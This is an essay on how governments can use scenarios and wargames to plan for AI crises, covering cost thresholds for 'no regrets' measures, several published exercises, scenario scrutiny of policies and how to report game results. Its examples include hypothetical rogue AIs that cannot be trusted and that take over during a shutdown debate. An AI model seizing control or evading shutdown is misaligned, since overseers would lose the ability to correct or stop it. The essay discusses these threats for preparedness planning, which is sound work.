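Suppose protecting the water supply costs $2 billion and would avert $100 billion of harm in an AI crisis. If that is the only benefit, the chance of the crisis must be at least 2% for the measure to be worth its cost. If it also prevents $1.5 billion of ordinary damage, only $0.5 billion of the cost remains to be covered, and the threshold falls to 0.5%. A measure is fully "no regrets" only when its ordinary benefits exceed its cost, because it is then worth doing even if the AI crisis is impossible.

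In ten runs of RAND's biological exercises with 119 participants, Shenk and colleagues found that the players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. The virus in their scenario came from an AI, but an early-warning system would also help against a virus from a bat, so it may be worth building even without knowing how likely the AI scenario is. RAND also plans to compare scenarios to find capabilities that are useful in several of them.

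The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) uses "no-regrets" more loosely, for actions that improve preparedness without requiring confident predictions. It describes a meeting of about 80 people at the US Capitol in September 2025, and its policy options include a coordination hub partly modelled on the National Counterterrorism Center. Such a hub might be a good investment, but it would need staff and money for years, and a government could regret it. Deciding whether to create one therefore still requires some estimate of how likely a crisis is, even if not a confident one.

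The participants also broadly agreed that uncertainty strengthens the case for early planning. This is true of plans that take few resources and are worth making even if the chance of a crisis is only 0.1%, since someone who is very unsure can hardly rule out a chance that small. Uncertainty does much less to support a measure that is worth taking only if the chance is at least 10%.

In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota report on a one-day workshop in Ottawa in March 2025, where about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives discussed possible futures up to 2030. They distinguish "no regrets" policies, useful in most futures, from "necessary bets", needed to prevent the worst outcome in a particular future. The usual approach is to carry out the "no regrets" policies and only prepare the "necessary bets". They think it may be necessary to carry out both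 as soon as possible, because AI could advance suddenly and the cost of acting now is "relatively modest".

They argue that even a 5% chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible for governments not to have plans. The threshold rule supports this. The 5% is the chance of the technology, not of a disaster, but if only one such future in ten went badly, the chance of disaster would still be 0.5%. The argument doesn't justify their most demanding recommendation, which is to prevent anyone in the world from developing AGI until a legitimate process has found the risk tolerable. That recommendation depends on their separate claim that methods of controlling AI don't appear to be on track, which is a claim about likelihood.

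Some of the bets also conflict. If AI stalls, the suggested policy is to remove regulatory obstacles to its rapid adoption. If it keeps advancing, the suggested policy is to set joint international limits, if needed, on how much of society to automate. A government can draft both policies, but it can't fully carry out both. Likewise, building the ability to stop AI development requires much less sacrifice than stopping it, and people can decide whether to stop later, when they may know more.

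### Three cabinets and FlowGPT

European officials recently faced a crisis of this kind in exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, and Shamir and colleagues published the results in July 2026. In the scenario, the danger came from criminals rather than a rogue AI, and they were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the players' own government had backed, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and was open-weight, meaning that anyone could download and run it.

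The officials spent time debating whether they were in a national crisis, and concluded that governments should agree in advance on what counts as one. They also had no independent way to assess FlowGPT and had to rely on its developer's account of the risks. Acting against the developer meant admitting that the state had backed a dangerous product. They lost their leverage over the developer in the second turn, since nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

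Some of this follows from the script, which made the government a sponsor of the company. A cabinet with no such ties would have found it easier to act. The confusion over what counts as a crisis probably has less to do with the script, and agreeing on a definition takes a few meetings. The definition would also be useful in a large cyberattack that didn't involve AI.

Shamir and colleagues give no probability for such a crisis in their summary. They call AI risks "emerging", which suggests that the risks are coming but not how fast or how surely. The missing probability hardly matters for agreeing on a definition. A government's own laboratory for testing AI models would cost more, but it would produce some of the information about likelihood needed for the more expensive decisions.

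### Testing a policy against a story

People can also use scenarios to examine a policy instead of a danger. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, an October 2025 post from the AI Futures Project, challenges anyone with a proposal to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each step, the writer of the story has to ask what happens next, and whether every government and company is already doing what best serves its interests.

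The project's staff found a gap in their plan this way. In their story, the United States and China agreed to pause before either had a superhuman coder. A robust agreement would need ways for each side to check that the other was complying, and much of that technology didn't exist. So they added a crash programme to develop it and changed their current policy priorities. The lesson applies even if their story is improbable, because any such pause would have the same problem.

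The AI Futures Project calls failing the test "a big red flag". Its example is a law that makes AI companies liable for harm. In *AI 2027*, the leading company has an AI it can't trust and a Chinese rival two months behind, and a liability law from 2026 would do little to change the company's next decision. But a failure in one story counts against a policy only to the extent that the story is likely or the policy was meant for it. The project accepts that a liability law may be sensible for someone whose main worry is criminals misusing AI.

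Passing shows that a policy could help, which is a level 2 claim. The project compares a scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid. A client should reject a bid without a blueprint, but a blueprint alone isn't enough to win the contract. For modest policies, the project suggests asking how much the scenario's author had to change the most expected story before the policy made a difference.

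One reader objected that governments often act on ego or whim, so a plan can't assume that they will follow their interests. The reply was that a plan is weaker if it works only when a major actor goes against its incentives, but it may still be reasonable if there is an argument that the actor will do so. Another reader pointed out that every scenario rests on unstated assumptions about who has the authority to decide and who will obey. In the "cautious Washington" run of the AI Futures game, for example, a president who wanted a pause could get one, so testing a proposal only in that run leaves out the hardest part, which is getting it adopted and obeyed.

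The project proposes to have people write their scenarios and then to discuss how likely the various futures are. It would be better to write down the probabilities first. The project warns that describing a future in painstaking detail may lead the author to overestimate its likelihood, as happened with Tetlock's experts.

Testing a plan against several scenarios helps, as long as nobody treats the share of scenarios with a given outcome as its probability. Three of the five Canadian scenarios contain superintelligence by 2030, but this doesn't imply a 60% chance. Cass-Beggs and da Mota deliberately favoured extreme futures because governments neglect them. The UK Government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* leaves out new government interventions so that officials can add their own and see what changes. A bad ending in that report describes a world in which the government hasn't yet responded,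 so it isn't a forecast.

A policy that works in every scenario needs little further argument. But *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* notes that most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others, and that choosing among them requires judging which scenarios are more likely.

### Writing up the result

Military wargamers have long had this problem. In *Communicating Uncertainty in #Wargaming Outcomes*, published by The Strategy Bridge, the test pilot Mark Jones Jr. writes that wargame-based estimates of Coalition casualties in the 1991 Gulf War, which the US administration used in its decisions, were more than 20 times too high. He quotes the wargaming historian Matt Caffrey, who observed that intelligence reports routinely include a confidence level, while wargame reports rarely do.

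Jones proposes that a report should describe the outcome in words and numbers, give the range of possible outcomes, and assess how often each would occur. The first two proposals would improve most reports on AI crisis games. The third needs more care than he gives it. He writes that leaders could have stood "firmly" on the casualty estimate if half of the simulations had produced figures of that size. But if the rules of the game made the enemy too strong, half of the simulations could have produced a figure 20 times too high.

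A report on an AI crisis game should begin with the game's premises, including the odds on any dice and who ruled on the players' moves. It should then give the number of runs and the outcome of each, including the uneventful ones. RAND's reports on Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots and Viral Uplift give the number of runs, a total of 20 across the three games. But RAND has run hundreds of such exercises, so a reader of those three reports can't tell whether the rest went the same way.

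Estimates of likelihood belong in a separate section with their own sources, such as measurements of AI progress or records of how long shutdowns take. The players' opinions can go there too, if the organisers ask for them privately before play and label them as opinions. Organisers seem to do this rarely. Smith and colleagues describe their procedure in detail, including what the notetakers listened for, but don't mention asking the players about probability. The Canadian organisers asked readers to set likelihood aside for a while and consider what would follow if a scenario occurred. That is a good way to start a discussion, as long as someone returns to likelihood afterwards.

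Finally, the report should make its level of claim clear. Suppose the organisers of the invented game, in which the AI took over in six runs out of ten, drafted a summary that said, "Our war games prove that a rogue AI will overwhelm Washington." The table gives three versions they could defend if they had done the work each one mentions.

| Level | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|
| **2: it could happen** | "A rogue AI could take over while the president's advisers argue about a shutdown, as it did in one run of our game. A grid engineer and two former White House officials checked each step and thought the whole chain was possible." |
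| **3: it happens in most runs** | "The AI took over in six of the ten runs of our game. In every run it began with bad goals and did research better than its makers, and the same two facilitators decided which moves worked." |
| **4: it would probably happen, given the premises** | "If a company built an AI like the one in our game, we think the chance of a takeover would be between 55% and 80%. We base this on shutdown tests at four data centres and a study of past White House decisions, not on the number of takeovers in the game." |

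The first version, combined with a rough judgement that the chance is above 0.1%, is enough to argue for the plan to isolate data centres. The third version still isn't enough to argue for the $100 billion restriction, because it leaves out how likely a company is to build such an AI. In each version, the conditions appear next to the claim because a journalist quoting the summary will probably copy only a sentence or two, without the appendix.
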